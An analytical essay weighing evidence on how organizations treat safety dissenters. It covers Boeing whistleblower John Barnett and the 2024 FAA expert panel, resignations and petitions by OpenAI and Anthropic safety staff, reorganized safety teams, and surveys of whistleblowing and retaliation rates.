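The most useful evidence about Barnett's treatment is what his managers wrote at the time. His complaint quotes a July 2014 review that marked him down for using email "to express process violations" instead of talking face to face. A corrective action plan the next month required him to stop using email to argue or stress a quality requirement. Although managers can reasonably ask an abrasive colleague to talk to people more, a quality manager's job depends on written records, and this plan discouraged Barnett from making them.

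The phrase "gray areas" in Barnett's reviews also has two plausible readings. Barnett said that managers who told him to work in gray areas meant outside the rules. Boeing's lawyers produced a review that asked him to learn to work in gray areas "while maintaining compliance or intent of the procedure", which fits their argument that the criticism was about his people skills. The words "or intent" leave some room for Barnett's reading, because a manager could claim to respect a procedure's intent while skipping its steps.

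Barnett's complaint gives some support to the idea that one manager was to blame. In it, he said Boeing demoted a senior quality manager in June 2013 for "unethical behavior" after his team reported the manager. But Barnett alleged that the next manager split up his team and kept up the pressure. He also said the corporate ethics office upheld his 2014 complaint about this second manager, but no action followed. If so, the problem went beyond one person, and people above the plant knew about it. It may still have been local, since Barnett testified that managers in Everett had usually backed him when he stopped work.

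Boeing also turned Barnett down for other jobs. He alleged that the company gave three different explanations for rejecting him for a post in New Orleans in 2016, and shifting reasons can be a sign of pretext. He also alleged that when a team chose him for a different job, higher management told the team he was "not going anywhere". In an internal email that Tully quotes, a manager called Barnett technically one of the best but wrote that most people "would give high fives and hugs if he left". The email supports Boeing's claim that colleagues found him difficult. It also makes the alleged refusal to let him transfer harder to explain innocently, because managers who merely disliked working with him had good reason to let him move.

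In January 2017, Barnett reportedly learned that he was one of 49 people named in an email titled "Quality Managers to get rid of". If many of the other 48 had also insisted on documenting defects, the list would suggest a campaign against dissent. Otherwise, it might have been a plan to cut staff.

Barnett filed a retaliation claim with OSHA on 16 January 2017 under the aviation whistleblower law. He went on medical leave a week later and retired on 1 March, citing stress. Boeing told the BBC that he had long planned to retire and did so voluntarily.

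Boeing says OSHA found in 2020 that the company had not violated his whistleblower protections. The case then went to a Labor Department judge. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Troubled by Death of Boeing Whistleblower, KKC Compiles Case's Legal Docket* (2024) lists the main orders that followed:

- On 31 May 2022 the judge refused Boeing's request to dismiss part of the case. According to Tully, the judge wrote that the complaint "adequately alleges a pattern of retaliatory conduct". The ruling let the claim go ahead but was not a finding that Boeing had retaliated.
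- On 17 November 2022 the judge dismissed a counterclaim in which Boeing accused Barnett of breach of contract.
- In September and December 2023 the judge granted one of Barnett's requests to compel the disclosure of evidence, and part of another.

More than seven years after he filed the claim, nobody had ruled on whether his complaints contributed to his treatment. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, argues that such delays add to the harm. Delays also make the law less useful as a source of evidence for outsiders, who may never learn what a full hearing would have found.

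#### His death and the settlement

Barnett died on 9 March 2024, aged 62, on the day he was due to continue his testimony in Charleston. The Charleston County Coroner's Office classifies the death as suicide in its *Coroner's Report* (2024). Cornwell reports in *Boeing whistleblower John Barnett died by suicide, coroner rules* that a separate police investigation reached the same conclusion. Police said he had longstanding mental health difficulties that had intensified in connection with the legal proceedings, according to a report republished by FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group. These findings don't settle whether Boeing had retaliated against him years earlier.

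His family continued the retaliation case and sued Boeing for wrongful death. In September 2025 they and Boeing asked a federal judge to approve a settlement. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Boeing agreed to pay $50,000 for the wrongful-death claim, including $20,000 for legal costs, and denied contributing to his death. A separate confidential agreement covered all his other claims, including retaliation, so the published sum doesn't show how much Boeing paid in total or how strong it thought the retaliation case was. Companies also settle weak cases to avoid the cost and publicity of a hearing.

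### The 2024 expert panel

Barnett, Pierson and Salehpour are known because they went public, and people who do that may differ from their colleagues. A better sample comes from *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's February 2024 report to the FAA. Congress had ordered the review after the MAX crashes, and the panel started work ten months before the door plug blew off.

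The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had run. It also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA staff. The Boeing interviewees worked at six sites and ranged from line workers to a board member. Some said that company lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

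The panel found that managers who set pay, promotions and discipline could also have to investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain, and that some employees hesitated to report problems for fear of retaliation. This is a conflict of interest even when the report isn't about the manager investigating it. The panel recommended a more independent process. Mohawk alleged a more direct conflict when he said Boeing had sent his Speak Up report to the managers he was complaining about.

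The panel also looked at the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs or inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganized their reporting lines to protect them, and the panel found that this had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still affect their salaries and furlough rankings. Some employees said that after they raised concerns about interference, their leaders behaved differently toward them or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it. These accounts resemble Salehpour's and come from people with no lawsuit or public profile.

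Employees doubted that Speak Up reports were anonymous and often did not hear what became of them. They preferred to tell their managers, which is mildly reassuring, since people who expected their managers to punish them would probably avoid doing so. But managers did not consistently enter the concerns into the company's safety system, so Boeing could not easily tell whether anyone had dealt with them.

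The report's main weakness is that it gives no proportions. It says "some" employees feared retaliation, which could mean a dozen of those interviewed or a hundred. Confidentiality agreements also kept Boeing's internal documents out of the report, so readers can't check how the panel interpreted them.

The panel published some evidence about Boeing's priorities that doesn't depend on anyone's testimony. In August 2023 the company changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". More tellingly, the product-safety measure made up only about 4 percent of executives' annual incentive award in 2022, although the board could also consider safety when judging individual performance. When the panel asked for data on whether Boeing's efforts to protect its FAA representatives were working, the company supplied none.

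### Counts of complaints

According to figures reproduced on the aviation forum SkyGoFly, OSHA recorded 32 whistleblower complaints against Boeing in the roughly three years before early 2024. Two ended with a payment to the employee, and five were still pending. OSHA closed the rest without action, most often because the employee had missed the filing deadline, which ranges from 30 to 180 days. A late complaint may describe real retaliation, so the closures don't show that Boeing treated those employees fairly.

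Boeing has roughly 170,000 employees, so 32 complaints in three years is about six a year for every 100,000 employees. That rate is low in absolute terms but hard to interpret without the rate at similar manufacturers. Some employees may also be too frightened to file.

Complaints to the FAA are also hard to interpret. Whistleblower Network News' *Report Details FAA's "Overwhelmed System" for Airline Safety Whistleblowers* describes an analysis of 728 complaints from across the aviation industry between 2020 and 2023. The FAA found no violation in more than 90 percent of the safety cases. According to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*, the FAA disputes parts of the analysis and attributes many dismissals to missing information or repeated allegations. A complaint dismissed for missing information may still have been sound.

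The complaints the FAA upheld are more informative. In one, a confidential source said that quality managers at a Boeing site in Everett were imposing time limits on work, which could let defective parts leave the site. The FAA (2022) lists the complaint as fully substantiated and closed in December 2018. The FAA thus confirmed at another plant the same conflict between speed and quality that Barnett described in South Carolina, and the person who reported it gained no publicity from doing so.

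### What a rise in reports means

Boeing received many more internal safety reports after the door plug accident. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) says that Speak Up submissions rose by more than 500 percent in the first two months of 2024, compared with the same months of 2023. It calls increased reporting "a sign of progress toward a robust reporting culture". The *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) puts the rise for all of 2024 at 220 percent.

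The number of reports depends on how many problems employees notice and what share of them they report. Suppose employees notice 1,000 problems a year and report 10 percent of them, which gives 100 reports. An increase of 220 percent takes the total to 320. That could mean employees now report 32 percent of the same 1,000 problems because they trust the system more. It could also mean problems have become more common, and employees notice 3,200 but still report 10 percent. Or an accident may have made employees look harder, so they notice defects that were already there.

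Other figures can help to separate these explanations:

- **Defects found by inspectors.** Audits don't depend on whether staff dare to speak. If they find fewer defects while reports rise, trust has probably improved.
- **Tips to the regulator.** Employees who trust the internal system have less reason to go outside it.
- **Names on reports.** A growing share of people who identify themselves suggests that they expect fair treatment.
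- **Seriousness.** Many new reports of near misses and small defects suggest that staff have become more willing to speak, while a jump in serious defects points to trouble in the factory.
- **What happens afterward.** Trust is more likely to last if people hear what the company did and few of them later complain of retaliation.

At Boeing, tips to the regulator rose even faster than internal reports. The FAA received 126 between 5 January and the end of May 2024, against 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). That is about 28 times the 2023 daily rate. The starting number was small and the accident drew attention to the FAA, so the increase doesn't prove that staff had lost faith in Speak Up. But if growing trust in the internal system fully explained the rise in internal reports, an outsider would not expect tips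 to the FAA to rise even faster.

The timing also suggests that the accident caused much of the rise. If Speak Up received 100 reports a month throughout 2023, Boeing's percentages imply at least 600 a month in January and February 2024, but no more than 264 a month for the rest of the year. Reporting would then have fallen by more than half after the initial shock, while remaining at up to about 2.6 times its 2023 level. The increase that lasted is better evidence of a change in habits than the early spike is.

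In early 2024, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks auditing 737 production. They alleged 97 cases of noncompliance at Boeing, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). The best reading of the surge in reports is therefore that employees became more willing to report problems that were already common. That is an improvement, but it is little evidence of whether Boeing fixed the problems they reported.

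### Boeing's reforms and later findings

Boeing made many changes after the MAX crashes. In 2019 it launched Speak Up, created a permanent safety committee of the board and arranged for all its engineers to report to the chief engineer. In 2020 it gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives over serious safety violations, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the employees who act for the FAA. In Washington state, the company, the machinists' union and the FAA now review some safety reports together. Joint review is a stronger safeguard than an internal hotline because outsiders see the reports.

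Boeing says it prohibits retaliation. Dave Calhoun, then its chief executive, told the Senate subcommittee in June 2024 that the company had disciplined people for retaliating, but he could not say how many. Boeing also said that it supported the expert panel's work and that it had more to do. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one.

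One episode from April 2024 counts in Boeing's favor. Boeing told the FAA that staff in South Carolina might have skipped required inspections where the 787's wings join its body. The Seattle Times' *Boeing 787 employees falsified inspection records; FAA opens probe* (2024) reports that the company admitted somebody had falsified the records. An employee had reported the problem, and the head of the 787 program publicly thanked that person. Barnett had said managers at the same plant punished him for documenting defects. Boeing acted under intense scrutiny, but it reported itself and brought on a new investigation.

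A survey the following month was less encouraging. Only 47 percent of about 2,100 Boeing manufacturing staff agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. The other 53 percent did not necessarily all report lower standards, since some may have been neutral. But Boeing concluded that schedule pressure was "still significant", even though the FAA was then limiting 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, compared with up to 52 in 2018.

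In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed the door plug accident on Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Workers had opened the plug without making the required record of its removal. Barnett had objected in 2014 to managers who wanted to replace such records with a spreadsheet. His warning was about a different aircraft at a different plant, so acting on it might not have prevented the accident, but it identified the same kind of failure.

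The FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines that September. Among other violations, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's FAA representatives to approve a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the representative had decided that the plane did not comply. The expert panel had warned about this kind of interference. The violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, so they don't show whether the changes Boeing made after the door plug accident have worked.

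In October 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to raise production to 42 aircraft a month. Reports, retaliation complaints and staff surveys since then are a better test of the reforms than those from 2024, because managers now have more to lose when somebody stops the line.

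## Interpreting resignations and public criticism

Boeing's best-known critics mostly raised their concerns while they still worked on its aircraft, whereas many of the best-known critics at the AI companies spoke out as they left. A resignation gets attention because it involves a named person and a specific date, but people quit for many reasons, and someone who quits over safety may have other reasons too.

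The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice facing unhappy members of an organization in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, makes them put off leaving and argue for longer. People are more likely to leave if complaining seems useless, but also if leaving is easy. A resignation may therefore mean that managers ignored someone, or only that the person could easily find another job.

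The threat of leaving also gives complaints more force. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days. A few safety researchers threatening to quit would have far less leverage.

Hirschman also noticed that leaving an organization doesn't free people from every harm it causes. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone, for example, is in as much danger after resigning as before. Some researchers who believe this stay because they hope to reduce the danger from inside, so the staff who remain may be just as worried as those who leave.

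### Five questions about a departure

Reporters sometimes attribute a departure to safety concerns when the person gave no such reason, so it helps to check the person's own statement first. If the person never raised the problem internally, managers had no chance to respond, and the departure shows little about how the company treats dissent.

The credibility of a person's stated reason for resigning depends partly on what they gave up by leaving. Where they go next helps show what they objected to. Someone who joins a rival probably objected to one company or got a better offer, while someone who leaves the industry probably objected to the industry itself. Colleagues may also confirm or dispute the person's account.

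The table applies these questions to three people who left OpenAI and one who left Anthropic.

| Person | Safety reason given | Raised inside | Gave up | Went to | Colleagues' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety | Yes, for some time, by his account | Leadership of a research team | Anthropic | Unnamed staff supported his complaint about computing power |
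| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Partly; he also wanted independence and freedom to publish | He showed executives a draft of his announcement | A senior post | Independent policy research | No direct confirmation known |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, November 2024 | The race between AI companies | Not known | Not known | Independent writing and research | He made no specific allegation to confirm |
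| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The race between AI companies | He signed a public petition; no internal complaint known | Anthropic equity that had not yet vested | Said he was leaving the industry | Two colleagues publicly agreed about the danger |

### Three departures from OpenAI

Leike co-led Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of its computing power. When Leike resigned, he wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Altman replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and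 was committed to doing it.

Other evidence supports Leike. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the week Leike resigned. Leike's case is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities because he complained about a measurable resource that the company had publicly promised. It is much weaker evidence of retaliation, because he described losing an argument over strategy and did not say that anyone had silenced or punished him. He also soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

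Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years and led its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Meyer reports that he objected to growing restrictions on his published research and thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he worked outside the industry. In his announcement, Brundage also accepted that some restrictions were reasonable and said he had helped write the company's rules. His complaint about research restrictions was milder than Kokotajlo's objection to a lifelong ban on criticism.

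An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was excited to learn from Brundage's work, and Brundage said it had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. The offers make retaliation unlikely, although they could also have helped OpenAI stay on good terms with a prominent critic. Meyer suggests Brundage may also have left because OpenAI had narrowed his job over the years and was moving his economists to a new chief economist, but Brundage didn't mention this as a reason.

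Adler had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, including on tests for dangerous capabilities. He left in November 2024 and explained why on X the following January. He wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him, that no company knew how to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend, and that racing made a solution less likely. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered him publicly. He didn't mention managers rejecting his warnings or mistreating him, so his post is evidence that an experienced employee feared the race, but it provides very little evidence about how OpenAI treated him.

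Fear of the exit agreements probably doesn't explain why Brundage and Adler were so mild. OpenAI had said months before either of them left that it was dropping the non-disparagement clause.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He argued that the companies' safety work, which he did not call fake, couldn't withstand the pressure to race, and that private companies should not decide on their own to build such powerful systems. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100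 million people overnight.

*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that the whistleblower had spent only four months at Anthropic, although the headline on Fortune's article says he quit in alarm at what he had seen in three years "at the lab". He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

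The word "whistleblower" in Mills's headline is misleading because Coxon disclosed no hidden hazard and accused nobody of suppressing a warning. His resignation is evidence that someone who helped build these models thought the race itself was irresponsible. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic makes safety decisions, since he had worked there only briefly and in a different part of the company.

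He is more believable because he gave up equity by resigning when he did. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any equity vests, and he left two months short of that. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which gave him some financial security, but his posts also attacked OpenAI and could have reduced its value. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

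Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune carried. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should increase AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) notes that Anthropic immediately committed to the essay's first step, which is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

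Agreeing with a critic is easier than acting on the criticism. The promise of access was a commitment outsiders could check, but Anthropic kept building the systems Coxon had warned about. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that the industry should not regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and also benefit from a slowdown that preserves its lead.

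### Reorganized safety teams

A company can weaken safety work by breaking up the team that does it, without punishing anyone. Teams also change for ordinary reasons, so a reorganization needs to be judged separately from the resignations around it. OpenAI made at least five relevant team changes in a little over two years.

| Date | Team | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it after both its leaders left. |
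| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | OpenAI disbanded it as Brundage left and moved the staff to other teams. |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded it and moved its seven employees. |
| July 2026 | All safety teams | OpenAI put them under an executive who also runs research. |
| Late July 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | OpenAI divided responsibility by subject, but denies disbanding the team. |

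Closing OpenAI's Mission Alignment team probably removed less technical safety work than closing Superalignment did. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit everyone.

The July merger affected more people. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the merger would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. This is reasonable, because a team that first sees a model just before its release can do little except object. Critics replied that safety staff who report to research leaders have less power to delay a product. NASA took the opposite approach after the Columbia disaster, when it set up independent technical authorities.

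The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without first asking OpenAI for comment, and later published the company's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

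Much of this dispute is about what counts as disbanding a team. Both sides agree that senior staff now handle different risks separately, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Putting these staff close to the engineers may help them notice problems. But Preparedness was one team that people could hold responsible for the overall assessment. Its former leader has also moved to a narrower role, studying AI that improves itself.

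In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. Somebody inside the company could therefore still delay a model, although outsiders don't know who made the decision. The slowdown is better evidence of that than the organization chart, even though OpenAI was under pressure from the Hugging Face breach at the time.

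Frequent reorganization may also discourage dissent. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that repeated reorganizations have frustrated OpenAI staff. An employee whose manager and team keep changing may struggle to find out who should answer a concern.

### Critics who stayed

Employees who criticize their company and keep their jobs get less attention than those who leave. The day after Coxon's posts, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that his colleague Samuel Marks wrote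 that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years.

No reprisal against either man has become public. This counts in Anthropic's favor, especially since Hubinger's remark about the missing plan could have alarmed investors shortly before a share sale. But his view was close to his chief executive's, and warnings of extinction can also make a product sound powerful. Skeptics have long suspected AI companies of using such warnings as marketing, though Coxon denied doing so. Anthropic would show more tolerance if it protected an employee who publicly opposed a particular release.

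Critics whom an organization tolerates can also lose their influence. Hirschman described how officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War became recognized as the in-house skeptics. Their colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, while predicting and discounting its objections. The skeptics kept their posts, and the war continued. Similarly, an AI company could employ people who openly fear extinction and still not change its plans.

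#### The Pacing the Frontier petition

By the three dismissed researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition, which appeared in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That number is plausible given two counts from 28 July. A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 330 signatures from OpenAI, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) quotes a count of 350 from that evening.

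Signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was not much of an act of dissent. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. Amodei, Chen and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause.

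Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have feared their managers despite the endorsements, and others may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers.

The later history of the signers is mixed:

- Coxon signed while at Anthropic and resigned six weeks later.
- Korbak, Wang and Balesni signed by name, about two months before OpenAI dismissed them.
- Saachi Jain signed and was still OpenAI's head of safety in mid-August.
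- Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, signed and had left OpenAI by mid-August.

OpenAI's restraint toward the other signers is weak evidence that it tolerates dissent, because a company has little reason to punish people for signing a petition it has endorsed.

#### Pressure on their own employers

A February 2026 letter is a somewhat better test because its signers made a demand of their own companies. Employees of Google and OpenAI urged both companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures. Engadget later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google employees.

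The letter was about how a government might use AI, rather than accidents or loss of control. But agreeing to it could have cost the companies military business, and no reprisal against the signers is publicly known. Because so many of the signatures came from Google, the letter is better evidence about Google than about OpenAI.

OpenAI's leaders have also given way to staff. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such dispute using internal Slack messages. The article appeared a day after news of the three dismissals. Winning an argument with the president doesn't necessarily mean an employee could stop a release.

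### Do many departures prove bad priorities?

A long list of departing safety researchers may partly reflect a company's growth. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. By July 2026, LinkedIn listed 10,473, according to a count that thezvi quotes. If one employee in ten left each year, the smaller company would lose 77 people and the larger one about 1,050. More safety staff would leave even if the company's priorities had not changed.

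Departures from other departments can help explain why safety staff leave. The Next Web cites Business Insider's count of twelve executives who left OpenAI between January and August 2026. They include the head of applications, who stepped down because of illness, and the chief revenue officer. If sales and product staff are leaving as fast as safety staff, the cause may be exhaustion, a reorganization or the job market.

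Rivals also compete for the same people. At least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta in 2025, and Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, both joined Anthropic in 2024. Meyer says Schulman left to concentrate on safe AI, but a researcher can move for that reason and still welcome a good offer. Long-serving OpenAI employees with vested equity could often afford to resign on principle, or to retire, as the company was worth $157 billion when Brundage left. Those still waiting for equity to vest may stay despite serious doubts, so a low number of departures doesn't prove that employees are content either.

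A company that employs more safety researchers has more who could resign, and a company that employs none will have no such resignations. Suppose one company employs 200 safety researchers and loses 20 in a year, while another employs 10 and loses two. Reporters would have ten times as many resignations to cover at the first company, although the second lost twice the share of its researchers.

These explanations work less well for OpenAI in 2024. Meyer writes that by August of that year, around half of its safety-focused staff had left in recent months. Growth can't explain the loss of half a team, and ordinary turnover rarely reaches that rate. The estimate came from Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, who told Fortune that a group of about 30 people working on the safety of AGI had shrunk to about 16. In a group that small, a few people leaving to follow an admired manager can change the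 rate a lot. Some may also have left because of the failed attempt to remove Altman, in which Ilya Sutskever, Superalignment's other leader, had taken part.

The departures came soon after Leike's complaint about computing power and the nine-day test of GPT-4o. Together, these events make it likely that many of OpenAI's safety staff believed the company was putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI could use its personnel records to compare the share of safety researchers who left with the share of other researchers of similar seniority and equity who did. That would show how far this belief, rather than money or office politics, drove the departures.

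## Estimating how many dissenters are never seen

Outsiders hear about dismissals, resignations and open letters because somebody made them public. They rarely hear about employees who told a manager about a danger that the manager then fixed, or about employees who noticed a danger and said nothing.

Outsiders see mainly the warnings that failed, so leaving out dissenters whose warnings succeeded makes an organization look worse than it is. Leaving out people who never voiced their objections makes it look better, because managers can't punish someone for an objection they never heard. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

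Suppose 1,000 employees at each of two companies notice a safety problem in the same year. At the first company, 600 report it, and managers fix most of the problems but punish six of the people who reported them. At the second, only 50 report it, and managers also punish six. If half of the punished employees go public, the press will carry three stories about each company. But the first company punished 1 percent of the people who reported a problem, while the second punished 12 percent, and 950 people at the second kept quiet.

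To tell such companies apart, an outsider needs to know what share of the people who notice a problem go on to report it, and what share of those who report it suffer for doing so.

### Surveys of federal employees

The US Merit Systems Protection Board hears federal employees' appeals against discipline and also studies the civil service. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) gives results from surveys in 1992 and 2010, both based on random samples from the government's personnel records. About 42,000 people answered in 2010, a response rate of 58 percent. The board asked whether they had personally seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in the past 12 months. For every 1,000 employees, the answers work out roughly as follows:

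| What employees said in 2010 | Number per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| They saw illegal or wasteful activity | 111 |
| They told somebody about it | 72 |
| They told their immediate supervisor | 37 |
| They told somebody and became known as the source | 31 |
| They became known and then faced a reprisal or a threat of one | 11 |
| They told the news media | Fewer than 1 |

"Somebody" includes friends, relatives and coworkers, so fewer than 72 told a person who could act. Among those who saw something, 5.1 percent told their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, and 1.8 percent told Congress. About 55 told their own supervisor for each one who told the media. That ratio is very rough because only about 30 respondents had gone to the media, and it would probably be lower at an AI company that journalists are watching closely. It can't be used to calculate how many dissenters stay hidden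 for each one who goes public.

The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that 44 percent of the employees who became known as the source said nothing had happened to them, and 7 percent said managers had given them credit. In a 1980 survey, those figures were 55 and 11 percent.

About 400 respondents in 2010 said they had faced a reprisal or a threat. Of these, 64 percent said coworkers or managers had shunned them, 50 percent said they had received a poor appraisal, and 46 percent said they had been given worse duties. Only 9 percent said their agency had fired them, so a count of dismissals would miss most of the harm, as it would at Boeing.

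Later surveys by the Merit Systems Protection Board suggest that perceptions of reprisal can change quickly. The share of federal employees who perceived reprisals for whistleblowing rose from 8.1 percent in 2010 to 14.3 percent in 2016, according to the Whistleblowers Blog. It must have fallen by 2021, because *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* found that only two kinds of misconduct, both involving partisan politics, were then more than two percentage points above their 2010 levels.

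### Surveys of private companies

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an association of compliance professionals, surveys employees of US for-profit companies. *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025) summarizes its latest US study, which had more than 2,800 respondents. In 2023, 46 percent had observed misconduct. Of those, 64 percent reported it, and 49 percent of the people who reported it thought they had suffered retaliation.

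The retaliation figure has varied a lot. It was 22 percent in 2011, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) put it at 79 percent in 2020, nearly double the 2017 figure. Companies are unlikely to have become so much harsher and then so much milder within six years. The pandemic may explain some of the rise, and changes in the questions may explain more. The Initiative's publications also give different figures for how many people reported misconduct in 2020, with 86 percent in the 2021 report and 71 percent in the 2025 announcement.

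In the 2020 survey, top managers were much more likely than staff without management duties to report misconduct (95 against 64 percent), but also much more likely to say they had suffered for it (92 against 45 percent). This is odd if fear of retaliation is the main thing that keeps people quiet. Among the ten countries surveyed, India had the highest rates of both reporting and retaliation, and Russia the lowest rates of both. Senior people may raise bigger problems and make more powerful enemies. Some respondents may also simply tend to answer yes.

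Given these problems, the surveys are better evidence that retaliation is common than of its exact rate. None of them checked whether the wrongdoing was real or whether managers would have acted the same way without the report.

### The meta-analysis and the fraud study

In their meta-analysis *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples in earlier studies, covering 18,781 people. They defined retaliation broadly to include job loss, demotion, worse working conditions and attacks on the person's character, among other harms. Their results show which factors correlate with whistleblowing and retaliation, so they don't provide a rate for either.

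In a meta-analysis, personal traits, the workplace and the type of wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they actually did. A company that asks staff whether they would report a safety problem may therefore learn little about what they will do. In data from Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*, more than 85 percent of employees said they would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who saw it did. Ethisphere sells ethics assessments to companies, so it has an interest in finding such a gap, but the meta-analysis gives independent reason to expect one.

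Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also concluded that features of the situation might be the best predictors of retaliation. This gives some support to judging organizations by how they treat dissenters. If retaliation depended mostly on the whistleblower's personality, it would be much weaker evidence about the employer.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started from scandals instead of a sample of employees. They looked at who had exposed each of the 216 reported fraud cases they could find at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 18 percent. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed many, while investors, auditors and the SEC exposed fewer than many people would expect.

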